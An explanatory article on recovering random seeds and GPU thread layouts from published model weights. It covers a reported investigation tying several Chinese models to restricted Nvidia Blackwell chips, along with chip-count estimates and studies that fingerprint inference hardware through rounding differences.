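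A numerical fault can protect these rows. When Liu and colleagues continued training an Nvidia model on Telugu text, the near-zero rows produced gradients so large that PyTorch's standard safeguard overflowed and set every gradient in the batch to zero, so the rows stayed frozen. Their proposed fix for existing models would let training update the rows, which would erase their patterns. For new models, they recommend exempting the input embedding from decay, as OLMo 2's developers did. In an untied model, this would preserve unused rows at full size.

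Re-initialisation removes the old values altogether. Developers re-initialise when they replace part of a model or add rows for new tokens. If they fill the new part with random numbers, it carries a trace of the chip that generated them, which may be a different type from the one that initialised the rest. Some developers instead fill rows for new tokens with an average of existing rows, so those rows have no random sequence of their own from which to identify a chip.

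## Recovering the seed and the chip type from finished weights

No simple formula turns a model's weights back into the seed they started from, but a computer can guess a seed, generate the starting values it would have produced, and compare them with what is left in the finished model. A reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Load Pytorch weights and see what seed it was trained on* said the seed couldn't be found unless someone had stored it along with a script for drawing the same values on the same setup. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, used the guessing method for the Unemployment Labs report of November 2026. Because the order of the values depends on the chip as well as the seed, he had to guess both together, and a successful guess identified both.

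### The search

Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, outlines the procedure. Written out in full, it has six steps:

1. Collect weights in which some of the starting pattern should survive, and set part of them aside.
2. Pick a candidate seed and a candidate thread layout.
3. For each collected weight, work out which thread would have filled its position and on which draw, and compute the value that thread would have written.
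4. Calculate the correlation between these values and the finished weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every combination of seed and layout, and keep the combination with the highest correlation.
6. Use that combination, unchanged, to generate values for the weights set aside in step 1, and calculate the correlation again.

Step 3 is fast because Philox can compute the value at any point in its sequence without generating the ones before it. In the earlier example, the table's first padding row starts at position 205,852,672. If the software filled that table first, with the counter at 0, thread 126,976 on a Hopper chip would have written that position on its draw 761. Each run of Philox supplies four draws, so the analyst runs it once for this thread with the counter at 190 and takes the second value. On a B200, thread 45,056 would have written the same position on draw 679, which is the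 fourth value at counter 169.

The correlation in step 4 doesn't depend on the overall size of the numbers. This helps because the analyst usually doesn't know what standard deviation the developer chose for the starting weights or how much weight decay has shrunk them since.

A seed that is off by one digit fits no better than any other wrong seed, so the analyst has to try seeds one at a time. PyTorch accepts about 18 billion billion seeds, far too many to try. DePue's search covered about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, which would be enough to test each of the 4.3 billion seeds that fit in 32 bits with about 1,400 layouts. A search like this would quickly find a short number such as 42 or 1234, which engineers often use, but it would almost certainly miss a seed picked at random from the full range.

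The analyst may need to try many layouts even though only a few chip types are plausible, because they must also guess how the developer divided each matrix among GPUs and in what order the software filled the blocks.

### How well a wrong guess can fit

Among trillions of guesses, some wrong ones will fit fairly well by chance, so the analyst needs to know how well the best wrong guess is likely to fit.

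Take one wrong guess first. The values it generates have nothing to do with the finished weights, so its correlation with them should be close to zero. It won't be exactly zero, because in any finite sample some of the numbers happen to line up. For n weights, the standard deviation of this accidental correlation is about 1/√n. An observed correlation r therefore lies this many standard deviations from zero:

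sigma ≈ r × √n

Trained weights are far from random. The formula holds for them, as for any weights, because the randomness in the calculation comes from the generated values, which are independent of one another.

The chance that a single wrong guess scores above some level z falls off roughly as e^(−z²/2). Among N wrong guesses, the expected number above z is therefore about N × e^(−z²/2). Setting this equal to 1 gives the level that about one guess should reach by luck:

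z ≈ √(2 ln N)

For 6 trillion guesses, ln N is about 29.4 and z is about 7.7, close to the 8 sigma or so that Unemployment Labs gives for the strongest chance match. Both figures are slightly too high because the formula leaves out a factor that makes extreme results rarer. An exact calculation puts the best wrong guess at about 7.3 sigma and the chance that any of the 6 trillion reaches 8 sigma at about 1 in 270.

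A larger search hardly raises this threshold. Trying a thousand times as many combinations would raise it from 7.7 to 8.5, and trying every seed PyTorch accepts, with one layout, would raise it to 9.4.

Unemployment Labs links six models to Blackwell. Its strongest result for each model is between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test in the report reaches 20 sigma. At 20 sigma, the chance that any of 6 trillion wrong guesses would do as well is less than 1 in 10⁷⁵. The six results are not fully independent, because Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro share a seed and may be versions of the same model, but each result is strong enough on its own to rule out luck.

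These numbers rule out luck, but not a programming error. For example, the sigma could also be enormous if the generated values had been contaminated with the weights they were meant to predict. At 1,385 sigma, such an error is far more plausible than coincidence, so the case for the method depends on checks that would expose one.

### Why a faint remnant is enough

The same formula gives the number of ordinary, trained weights needed to identify a seed. For example, a correlation of 0.01 over 100 million weights gives 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 sigma. The next table shows how many weights an analyst must compare to reach the level of the best chance match, and to reach 20 sigma.

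| Correlation with the starting values | Weights needed for 8 sigma | Weights needed for 20 sigma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 640,000 | 4 million |
| 0.001 | 64 million | 400 million |

Four hundred million weights is a small part of a model with hundreds of billions, so the amount of calculation is a more serious limit than the number of weights. Testing a guess against weights with a correlation of 0.01 takes 10,000 times as many values as testing it against untouched ones, and the analyst has to do this for every guess. It therefore makes sense to find the seed using the few rows that training never corrected, and then test it further on the ordinary weights. Only one guess is left by then, so comparing it with hundreds of millions of weights takes little computation. Finding the seed is much harder if the model has no untouched rows.

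The table's first row understates how well untouched weights identify the right guess, because the formula is meant for small correlations. If the weights are stored in BF16, a wrong guess has about a one in a thousand chance of matching any given weight exactly. A search of 6 trillion guesses would have less than a 1% chance of turning up a wrong guess that matches five weights in a row, and a wrong guess would practically never match a whole row of several thousand.

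Different kinds of evidence can produce the same sigma figure. A result of 49 sigma could come from a perfect match over 2,400 weights or from a correlation of 0.005 over 96 million. The top figure of 1,385 sigma requires at least 1.9 million weights, even if they match perfectly.

### Testing the winner

The top combination's score is inflated because the analyst picked that combination for its high score. If the analyst tries 6 trillion wrong guesses, the best one will still score about 7 sigma by chance on the weights used for the search.

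The analyst deals with this by testing the winning combination on the weights set aside in step 1. A combination that won by luck will score around zero on them, while the correct one should fit them about as well as it fitted the first set. Because only one combination is tested, the threshold can be much lower, and a score of 5 sigma would occur by luck only about once in 3.5 million tests. The test is especially demanding if the weights set aside come from a different block. The analyst then has to predict how far through the random sequence the software had got when it filled that block, so the test covers the whole account of how the software initialised the model.

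Finding the right seed doesn't automatically identify the layout. In the earlier example of a 7,168 × 2,048 matrix, a Hopper chip and a B200 with the same seed agreed on fewer than 2% of the positions. If the whole matrix were untouched, even that overlap would give the wrong chip a score of about 70 sigma, compared with about 3,800 sigma for the right chip.

The gap between the best layout's score and the other layouts' scores is therefore stronger evidence for a chip type than the best score itself. Rows far into a large table avoid the problem because the layouts no longer agree there at all. *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* (Jones, 2026) describes a chart from the report that makes this comparison for three models. The correlation peaks at 132 SMs for DeepSeek-V3, at 148 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and at 152 for Kimi K3.

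### Physical chips

The search relies on a simulation of what PyTorch would do on each chip. DePue also ran PyTorch on the actual chips with the recovered seeds to see whether it produced the same starting values.

DePue chose 469 rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash that appeared to have kept their starting values. Antipov (2026) reports the results in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, an article on a Russian security news site. An ordinary copy of PyTorch on a B300 reproduced 461 of the rows with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of these matched bit for bit. An H100, a Hopper chip, failed to reproduce them. A GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows from Kimi K3.

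The bit-for-bit matches are the most persuasive part of this evidence, because identical rows agree in every stored digit across thousands of weights, while highly correlated rows can still differ in size. The matches also suggest that weight decay never shrank these rows, which would be the case if DeepSeek exempted its input embedding from decay. Training may have slightly changed the remaining 24 rows because their tokens occurred a few times in the training text.

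Because DePue selected the rows, the figure of 461 out of 469 doesn't indicate how much of the table survived. The selection otherwise matters little, because choosing among a model's rows could not produce hundreds that match a B300's output to the last bit if that output were unrelated to the model.

These rows probably also account for the report's highest score, 1,385 sigma. If each row has 4,096 weights, the 469 rows contain 1,921,024 weights, and a perfect match across all of them would give 1,386 sigma.

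The H100's failure to reproduce the rows shows that the seed alone doesn't determine them. If it did, any GPU would have produced the same rows, and they would contain no information about hardware. The B300's success also makes a serious mistake in the simulation unlikely, because a real chip running standard software produced the numbers in DeepSeek's file. The match can't show that DeepSeek used a B300 in particular, since a B200 also has 148 SMs.

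Thirteen rows is a much smaller sample than 469, but it is still plenty, because a single untouched row of a few thousand weights would score above 50 sigma.

DePue tested only these two of the six models on physical Blackwell chips. For the other four, the identification of Blackwell depends on the simulated search and the weights held out from it.

### Models whose hardware was already known

Unemployment Labs also compared its chip readings with the hardware that developers had publicly disclosed for 24 of the models it examined. The two matched in every case.

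The strength of this result depends on how many of the 24 models were trained on Blackwell chips, but the report's headline result gives only the total. Hopper probably dominates the list, because most large open models with disclosed hardware date from the years when it was the leading generation. If 23 of the 24 models were trained on Hopper, a method that always answered "Hopper" would have got 23 right without using the weights at all.

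The report singles out a Blackwell model, Nvidia's own Nemotron-3 Ultra. The model's technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training, and DePue's method gives 152 SMs, the correct number for that chip. The case is valuable because Nvidia had no reason to hide or misstate its hardware. But it is a single case, and naming the chip for one phase doesn't establish what Nvidia used for the others.

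The Hopper models test for a different error, mistaking Hopper for Blackwell, which would matter most to a company accused of using restricted chips. If there were 23 Hopper models and the method misread none of them, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 12% at the 95% confidence level. So the 24 models can't establish by themselves that a Blackwell reading is reliable. They are better at exposing gross mistakes, such as a wrong thread formula, which would probably have caused a disagreement somewhere on the list.

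The method identifies the chips that generated the starting values, while developers normally disclose the chips they used for training. If the two match in all 24 cases, developers must usually use the same type of chip for both.

### The AMD alternative

The thread layout reveals the number of SMs, but other companies' chips could match Nvidia's number. AMD's MI300X, a data-centre GPU, divides its work among similar units, and PyTorch gives them the same number of threads each. An operator can configure the chip to use only 148 or 152 of these units. According to Owen, DePue's team confirmed that an MI300X configured this way puts the random numbers in the same order as a Blackwell chip.

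Telling Nvidia chips from AMD chips depends on differences in the last digits of the results their math libraries produce. Most of these differences disappear when the developer rounds the weights to 16 bits for publication. A difference survives only where the value lay so close to the boundary between two 16-bit numbers that Nvidia's result rounds one way and AMD's the other.

The researchers found 377 values in the preserved rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash for which Nvidia and AMD chips give different results. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 of these and AMD's in none. The other 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had slightly altered them. If DeepSeek had used AMD chips, nearly all 377 should have matched AMD's result, so this comparison rules out the MI300X for V4-Flash.

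The test did not identify the chip's manufacturer for the other five models. One likely reason is that it needs weights intact to the last digit. Weight decay can multiply a row hundreds of thousands of times by a number just below 1, with the result rounded at each step. The row's pattern is then almost perfect, but its last digits are useless. Such a row can identify the seed and the layout but not the manufacturer.

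Unemployment Labs considers AMD very unlikely for these five unsettled models because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker for the four models that read as 152 than for MiniMax-M3, which reads as 148. A full MI300X has 304 units, so an operator might get 152 simply by splitting each chip in half to run two jobs. There is no such explanation for 148. V4-Flash, the one model for which the researchers could exclude AMD, also reads as 148.

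On the other hand, a developer that split its chips in half for training would lose much of the benefit of having large ones. It would also be a strange coincidence if several Chinese companies had used AMD chips in a configuration that exactly matches the Nvidia chips officials had accused two of them of using. And the MI300X needs a licence for export to China, so if one of the five models was trained on it, the claim about Blackwell would be wrong for that model, but the developer would still have had access to a restricted chip.

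### Independent checks

Other research supports the idea that starting values leave lasting traces. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SeedPrints*, found that a model's random starting values bias its predictions before any training, and that this bias differs from seed to seed and persists after training. But their technique does not recover the seed or the chip type.

DePue has published a repository with scripts and selected rows of weights for five models, including DeepSeek-V3, so anyone can repeat the comparisons. Jones points out that releasing code is different from independent replication. Someone who runs DePue's scripts on DePue's rows will reproduce any mistake in either. A proper replication would start from the developers' own files on Hugging Face, use newly written code to extract the rows and generate the candidates, and run PyTorch on a B300 or GB200.

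Replicating the findings would take far less work than the original search. Once the seed is known, there is one combination to test instead of 6 trillion. The software and the models are free to download, and DePue ran the Kimi K3 test on a rented GB200. Antipov wrote on 16 November that nobody had yet independently confirmed all the findings, and no replication appears to have been published by early December 2026.

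## What the method found in Chinese and other models

Six models from four Chinese developers read as Blackwell, while earlier models from the same four read as Hopper. The developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax (an AI company in Shanghai) and Ant Group (which runs the payment app Alipay). Unemployment Labs opens its report with eleven of their models:

| Developer | Model | Released | Chip reading |
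|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Hopper |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Hopper |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Hopper |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 | April 2026 | Hopper |
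| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash | August 2026 | Hopper |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 |

DeepSeek and Moonshot had named the H800 as the chip behind the first three Hopper models (DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5). The report's table lists no such disclosure for MiniMax-M2.7 or Ling-3.0-flash, so either could have started on any of the Hopper chips that share a layout. The table also lists none for the six Blackwell models.

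DeepSeek released V4-Flash and V4-Pro on the same day, but the method's readings for them differ. If both readings are right, DeepSeek had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell system. The GB200 and GB300 come in machines built around Nvidia's own central processor, so DeepSeek couldn't have turned one kind of system into the other by changing a setting.

A new version of PyTorch is a poor explanation for these results. It could look like a new chip if it used a different number of threads, but it would have to produce exactly the thread counts of the two Blackwell groups, which correspond to 148 SMs for some developers and 152 for others. Ling-3.0-flash also still showed Hopper traces four months after DeepSeek released V4. For V4-Flash, the test on a real H100 also counts against this explanation.

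The results for DeepSeek and Moonshot agree with what US officials had already alleged. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Nearly four months later, the method classified K3's training chips as GB200 or GB300. A result of B200 or B300 would have counted against Kratsios's account, so the agreement supports it, but only modestly, because there were only two Blackwell groups to choose between.

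K3 also has the same 152-SM reading as Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, the model whose developer named the GB200 for one phase of training.

The earlier accusations that Unemployment Labs mentions in its summary concerned only DeepSeek and Moonshot. Much less outside evidence supports the readings for MiniMax and Ant Group.

### A mixed model and a shared seed

Moonshot posted Kimi K2.7-Code six weeks before K3. The model is built on Hopper-era weights, but Unemployment Labs found that a small part of it matches the B200 or B300. The most likely explanation is that Moonshot added or replaced that part and filled it with new random numbers on a newer chip.

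This case is useful because one model gives two readings. If the way Moonshot rounded or saved its files had created a false Blackwell pattern, it should have affected the older weights too. The case also indicates that Moonshot had access to a Blackwell chip by early June 2026.

This finding is almost no evidence of how many chips Moonshot had, because a single GPU can fill a small part of a model in well under a second, and Moonshot could have rented one by the hour.

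Separate evidence of B300s at Moonshot comes from *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report that the company signed a deal to rent 32 servers with these chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. Nvidia's standard B300 server holds eight GPUs, so the deal would cover 256 chips. They could have produced the new part of K2.7-Code, but not K3's starting values, because they have the wrong number of SMs.

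Kimi K3.1-Pro, released in November, has the same seed as K3. Unemployment Labs suggests it may be a checkpoint of K3 with further post-training, in which case it inherited K3's starting values. But developers often leave the seed unchanged between runs, so Moonshot could also have started a new run with the same seed.

Comparing the two models' ordinary weights should show whether K3.1-Pro is a continuation of K3 or a separate run from the same starting values. If it is a continuation, most of its weights should be very close to K3's, because post-training usually changes weights only slightly. The weights of two separate runs would differ much more. Until someone reports that comparison, five is a safer count of Blackwell training runs than six.

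If K3.1-Pro is a continuation, its reading also doesn't show which chips Moonshot was using in November. A reading reflects the chips used when the developer last initialised the weights being tested, which can be long before the release. Even a new model is initialised well before its release. If K3 took two to three months to train, Moonshot must have generated its starting values by about May.

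A version number doesn't reliably show whether a developer started afresh. Ant Group apparently trained Ling-3.1-flash from new starting values, even though it is numbered like a small update to Ling-3.0-flash, which came out two months earlier. An update would have kept the older model's Hopper pattern, which Ling-3.1-flash lacks.

The method could also be tried on a newer DeepSeek model that isn't among the eleven in the table. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a model split into an encoder and a decoder. A change that large probably required at least some new starting values, so a reading could reveal which chips DeepSeek was using after V4.

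### Developers that still read as Hopper

The newest models that Unemployment Labs could read from Alibaba (maker of Qwen), Zhipu (also known as Z.ai, maker of GLM), Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all came out as Hopper. This is some reassurance that the method doesn't label every recent Chinese model as Blackwell.

These results are weaker evidence that the five companies had no Blackwell chips. A company could have built its latest release on weights it initialised a year or two earlier, as Moonshot did with K2.7-Code. It could also be using Blackwells to run finished models for customers, or to train a model it hasn't released.

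The tally can't measure Nvidia's share of Chinese training either. A model that started training on Huawei chips would normally have no Nvidia layout, so it would not appear in the list of readings. Meituan, a delivery company that also develops AI models, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on chips other than Nvidia's, and the search found no Nvidia pattern in that model.

Other evidence does suggest that Nvidia chips dominate. Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. Zhipu seems to train on both kinds of chip. It boasted in a job advertisement that it trained its image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on domestic chips, but the traces in the newest GLM model that the method can read point to Nvidia's Hopper chips.

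Readings like these could fill a large gap in public knowledge about training chips, and not only for Chinese models. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's site and found no public indication of the training chips for more than 40% of them.

### Estimating the number of chips

Unemployment Labs also estimated how many Blackwell GPUs each training run needed. The random numbers play no part in this. The estimate starts from the amount of arithmetic that training requires, and assumes that the type of chip that initialised a model also trained it:

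number of chips ≈ (6 × active weights × training tokens) ÷ (peak speed of one chip × 0.35 × length of run)

The top half is the total number of calculations. For each token, the model multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. Only active weights count, because many large models send each token through just a few of their specialised parts, called experts. The 0.35 in the bottom half allows for the time chips spend waiting for data or for one another.

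DeepSeek-V3 is the one model in the table for which outsiders can check the answer. According to DeepSeek's own report on V3, the model has 671 billion weights, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.
2. An H800 can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format. At 35% use, that is 346 trillion.
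3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 9.5 billion seconds of work for one chip, or about 110,000 chip-days.
4. A run of 55 days would therefore need about 2,000 chips, and a run of 44 days about 2,500.

This reproduces the 2,000 to 2,500 chips that Unemployment Labs gives for V3. DeepSeek disclosed 2,048.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because DeepSeek also published the total chip time for pre-training. That total, 2.664 million hours, works out to 54 days on 2,048 chips, so anyone making the estimate can choose a run of about the right length. With the two to three months that Unemployment Labs assumes for most of the Blackwell models, the same formula gives only 1,200 to 1,800 chips for V3.

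The 35% is also very close to the 34.6% that DeepSeek achieved by this measure, but the measure depends on which peak speed the analyst chooses. V3 did most of its arithmetic in FP8, for which the H800's peak speed is twice as high, so DeepSeek used only about 17% of what the chip could do in that format. An analyst who combined the FP8 peak with 35% use would have estimated half as many chips. The V3 example shows that the formula works with good inputs, but nobody outside the companies knows how good the inputs are for the Blackwell runs.

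The estimates for those runs are:

| Model | Wider range of Blackwell GPUs | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 to 8,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 to 6,000 | 2,000 to 2,500 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 to 6,500 | 1,100 to 1,650 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 to 4,500 | 1,000 to 1,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 to 2,000 | 500 to 600 |

For V4-Flash, the assumed run is shorter, at six to eight weeks. The best estimates are too narrow for figures this uncertain. K3's best estimate accounts for almost no uncertainty beyond the length of the run, since 2,000 chips for three months and 3,000 chips for two months do the same amount of work. The wider range is more credible, and its top is eight times its bottom.

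Antipov's article of 16 November gives higher figures from the same research: about 4,500 chips for K3, about 3,000 for V4-Pro, and about 12,000 for all five runs, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. The best estimates in the table add up to 6,600 to 9,250. Because the article appeared after the report, the higher figures probably come from a revised version. But the report's front page carries only its original date of 12 November, so the higher figures could instead be earlier ones that DePue later revised down.

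The figure of 4,500 is well inside the wider range for K3, so the disagreement matters less than it seems to. For the same two-month run, lowering the assumed use of the chips from 35% to 23% would raise the estimate from 3,000 chips to 4,500.

Owen notes that DePue plainly states a lack of confidence in these numbers. Antipov adds that the companies haven't disclosed enough about their data, efficiency or schedules for anyone to calculate them exactly.

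All of this uncertainty carries over to the cost estimates. Unemployment Labs assumes about $70,000 per GPU, based on a Wall Street Journal report that 36,000 Blackwells for the Chinese company ByteDance to use in Malaysia would cost more than $2.5 billion. At that price, the largest of the five clusters would cost $150 million to $200 million, and all five together more than half a billion dollars. These are purchase prices, so a company that rented its chips for three months would have paid far less.

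The report also estimates that the companies' total spending on restricted GPUs is "likely in the billions". This doesn't follow from the calculation, which covers only the final training runs. But it may well be true, because developers also need chips for experiments, failed runs and serving customers.

The rough scale of chip use is more certain than any single estimate. Even the lowest estimate, 200 chips for MiniMax-M3, is far more than an engineer could have briefly borrowed. The supply was also clearly large enough for the highest estimate. Owen cites the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that Malaysia alone imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025.

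### Replies and criticism

Most public statements by the companies and officials predate the report or concern other evidence. *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, covered the findings four days after the report was published and quoted no response to them from the four developers, Nvidia or the US government. Moonshot's denial concerned the rental documents. Kratsios had made his accusation in July, when neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment.

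Nvidia has changed its position on chip smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) sets the two statements side by side. The second makes it harder to dismiss the readings as impossible, but Huang did not confirm that any particular model was trained on smuggled chips.

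The findings matched what some in the industry already believed. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* called the evidence "strong" and said it was an open secret that Blackwell chips were in China, "whether physically or virtually". Two days before the report came out, China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quoted Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who thought Chinese companies were still training on "cutting-edge Nvidia chips". The findings still need to be replicated, because people tend to scrutinize a result less when it confirms what they already believe.

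The main criticism in the coverage concerns wording. Owen points out that the technology site TechCrunch described the models as trained on restricted chips, whereas the report's evidence covers only initialisation. The report's own wording is partly responsible. Its summary says the pattern "supports, without proving" that the models were trained on Blackwell chips, but its first main finding is that six models "read as Blackwell-trained".

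DePue went further on social media, claiming "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had built their newest models on Blackwell. PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) quotes the post but calls the evidence "only circumstantial" (in Polish). "Conclusive" is nearly justified for the chip that initialised V4-Flash, because a B300 reproduced hundreds of rows exactly. It is too strong for the other five models, where AMD chips remain a remote possibility, and for the claim that the models were trained on Blackwells.

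A developer could contest the reading itself. DeepSeek, for example, has the original training code for V4-Flash and presumably the seed, so it could publish both and show that another chip produces the same 445 rows.

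## Rounding differences between chips

A model's starting values are generated before training begins, so identifying the chip that produced them doesn't show which chip did the training. The rounding differences that distinguished Nvidia from AMD in V4-Flash's starting values also arise at every step of training, so in principle they could identify the training chip. So far, though, outsiders can use rounding differences only to identify the chip that runs a finished model, and identifying the one that trained it requires the developer's records.

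### Why two chips get different answers

BF16 keeps eight binary digits of each number, so between 256 and 512 it can store only even numbers. Suppose a chip adds 256, 1 and 1 and rounds to BF16 after each addition:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

In the top line, 256 + 1 makes 257, which is halfway between two numbers that BF16 can store. The usual rule for ties rounds it down to 256, and the same thing happens when the chip adds the other 1. In the bottom line, the chip adds the two 1s first and then adds their sum to 256, so neither gets lost.

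Chips normally keep the running total of a long sum in 32 bits, which makes rounding errors much smaller but doesn't remove them. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 10,000 products of 0.02 and 0.005, which should total exactly 1. An A100 gets 0.99999994 and an H100 gets 0.99999905.

A difference this small can grow when the software rounds the total to 16 bits. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* adds 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in two orders. The true sum is almost exactly halfway between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers, so one order gives 23.375 and the other 23.390625.

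A chip's circuits determine part of the order in which numbers are added. Nvidia GPUs do most of their arithmetic in tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the products. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how they do this. In BF16, a tensor core on an A100 adds eight products at a time to a running total. It lines up all nine numbers with the largest, cuts off any digits outside a fixed-width window, and adds what remains. The arrangement differs between generations of chips, and software can't change it.

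Software determines the rest of the order. A large matrix multiplication needs many of these small blocks, and Nvidia's software library has many routines for combining them. The library selects a routine based on matrix size, number format and chip, and two routines may split the same sum at different points. Results also differ for exponentials and square roots, because each generation of chips approximates them with its own built-in tables.

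These rounding differences are not random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI start-up Thinking Machines, points out that a GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same bits every time. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested whole language models from several developers and found that the results repeated exactly as long as the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, the batch size (how many requests the chip processes together) and the way the model was split among GPUs stayed the same. Two A100s rented from different cloud companies produced identical bits, even though one was a plug-in card and the other sat directly on the server's main board.

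The exceptions came from a few routines in which threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. One of these routines made a model from Alibaba's Qwen family give slightly different results on every run, and switching to another routine for the same weights removed the differences.

### Identifying the chip that runs a model

Differences that repeat exactly can serve as a fingerprint. In an early demonstration, *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) tested ordinary processors rather than GPUs. They ran three image-recognition networks on nine machines, three local and six rented in the cloud. They gave every machine the same trained network and the same picture, then compared the resulting probabilities bit by bit. On the simplest network, which reads handwritten digits, the machines fell into four groups, with identical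 results within each group. On each of the two larger networks, they fell into six. The only AMD processor matched three Intel machines on the simplest network but matched no other machine on the larger two.

Many services return only a label, such as "cat", and not the probabilities behind it. The researchers therefore adjusted pictures until a network's two highest probabilities were almost equal, so that a difference in the seventh digit could change the label. For one of these pictures, an Intel machine returned the label 9 and the AMD machine returned 4. Of the 100 pictures made for each network, the label differed between machines for 48 with the simplest network, and for 12 and 3 with the larger ones.

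In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to GPUs and language models. They prompted a model to produce random words and recorded the scores of the 256 most likely tokens at each step. Then they trained a simple classifier to recognise the hardware and software from the bit patterns of these scores.

In one test, the classifier had to choose among 18 combinations of three Nvidia GPUs, two 16-bit number formats and three versions of the software for attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. It was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. It identified every BF16 system correctly but only about 68% of the FP16 systems, probably because BF16 keeps fewer digits, which makes the rounding differences larger.

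The researchers also tried the method on rented GPUs running a program that companies use to serve models to customers, and it reached 99.1% accuracy across 16 combinations. In another test, it told apart Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI300X and Amazon's Inferentia chip, each in two number formats, with 96.4% accuracy. It couldn't distinguish two older Nvidia cards, the RTX 8000 and RTX 2080 Ti, which belong to the same generation and gave identical results.

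All these tests assume that the analyst knows which model is running and can run it on every candidate chip. When the classifier was tested on language models it hadn't been trained on, its accuracy ranged from 23% to 60%, against 25% for guessing. That test covered only number formats, which are easier to tell apart than GPUs. The batch size also had to match, and a customer normally can't see how many other people's requests a company is processing at the same time.

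Wimbauer and colleagues used only the text of the answers, not the scores. They built 30 systems from three Nvidia GPUs (the A100, the H100 and the smaller L4), four serving programs and six versions of the attention software. On each system they ran three small language models with prompts designed to make tiny differences visible. The prompts were 5,000 yes-or-no questions, 1,700 passages with an odd string of characters to recall, 150 long texts with a number hidden in them, and 100 requests to repeat a word or sentence 100 times.

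The method's accuracy depended heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the likeliest token, and the method identified the GPU, the serving program and the attention software every time, with as few as 113 prompts. This was a fairly easy test, because each system always gives the same answers at this setting and the classifier only had to match them to a set it had already recorded.

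Chatbots usually run at higher temperatures, where the method identified the GPU correctly 78% of the time at 0.3, 59% at 0.6 and 58% at 0.9, compared with 33% for guessing. It needed repeated answers to each prompt to reach even this accuracy. Training the classifier at one temperature and testing it at another reduced accuracy to between 34% and 42%, little better than guessing. Testing it on a batch size missing from the training data reduced accuracy less, although for one model accuracy at temperature 0 still fell to 68%.

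A company that wanted to hide which chips it runs a model on could add a little noise to the model's scores, and Zhang and colleagues suggest doing this by flipping random bits. To keep the text from revealing the chips too, the noise would have to be strong enough to change some answers. Most chatbot users would never notice, but the changes could matter in fields such as medicine.

### Chip or software?

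Software can change a model's results as much as the chip does, or more. When Cankaya compared the sources of rounding differences, the number format had the largest effect, followed by the attention software and then the type of chip. Batch size usually mattered less. On the same A100, moving from version 11.8 of Nvidia's CUDA software to version 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing.

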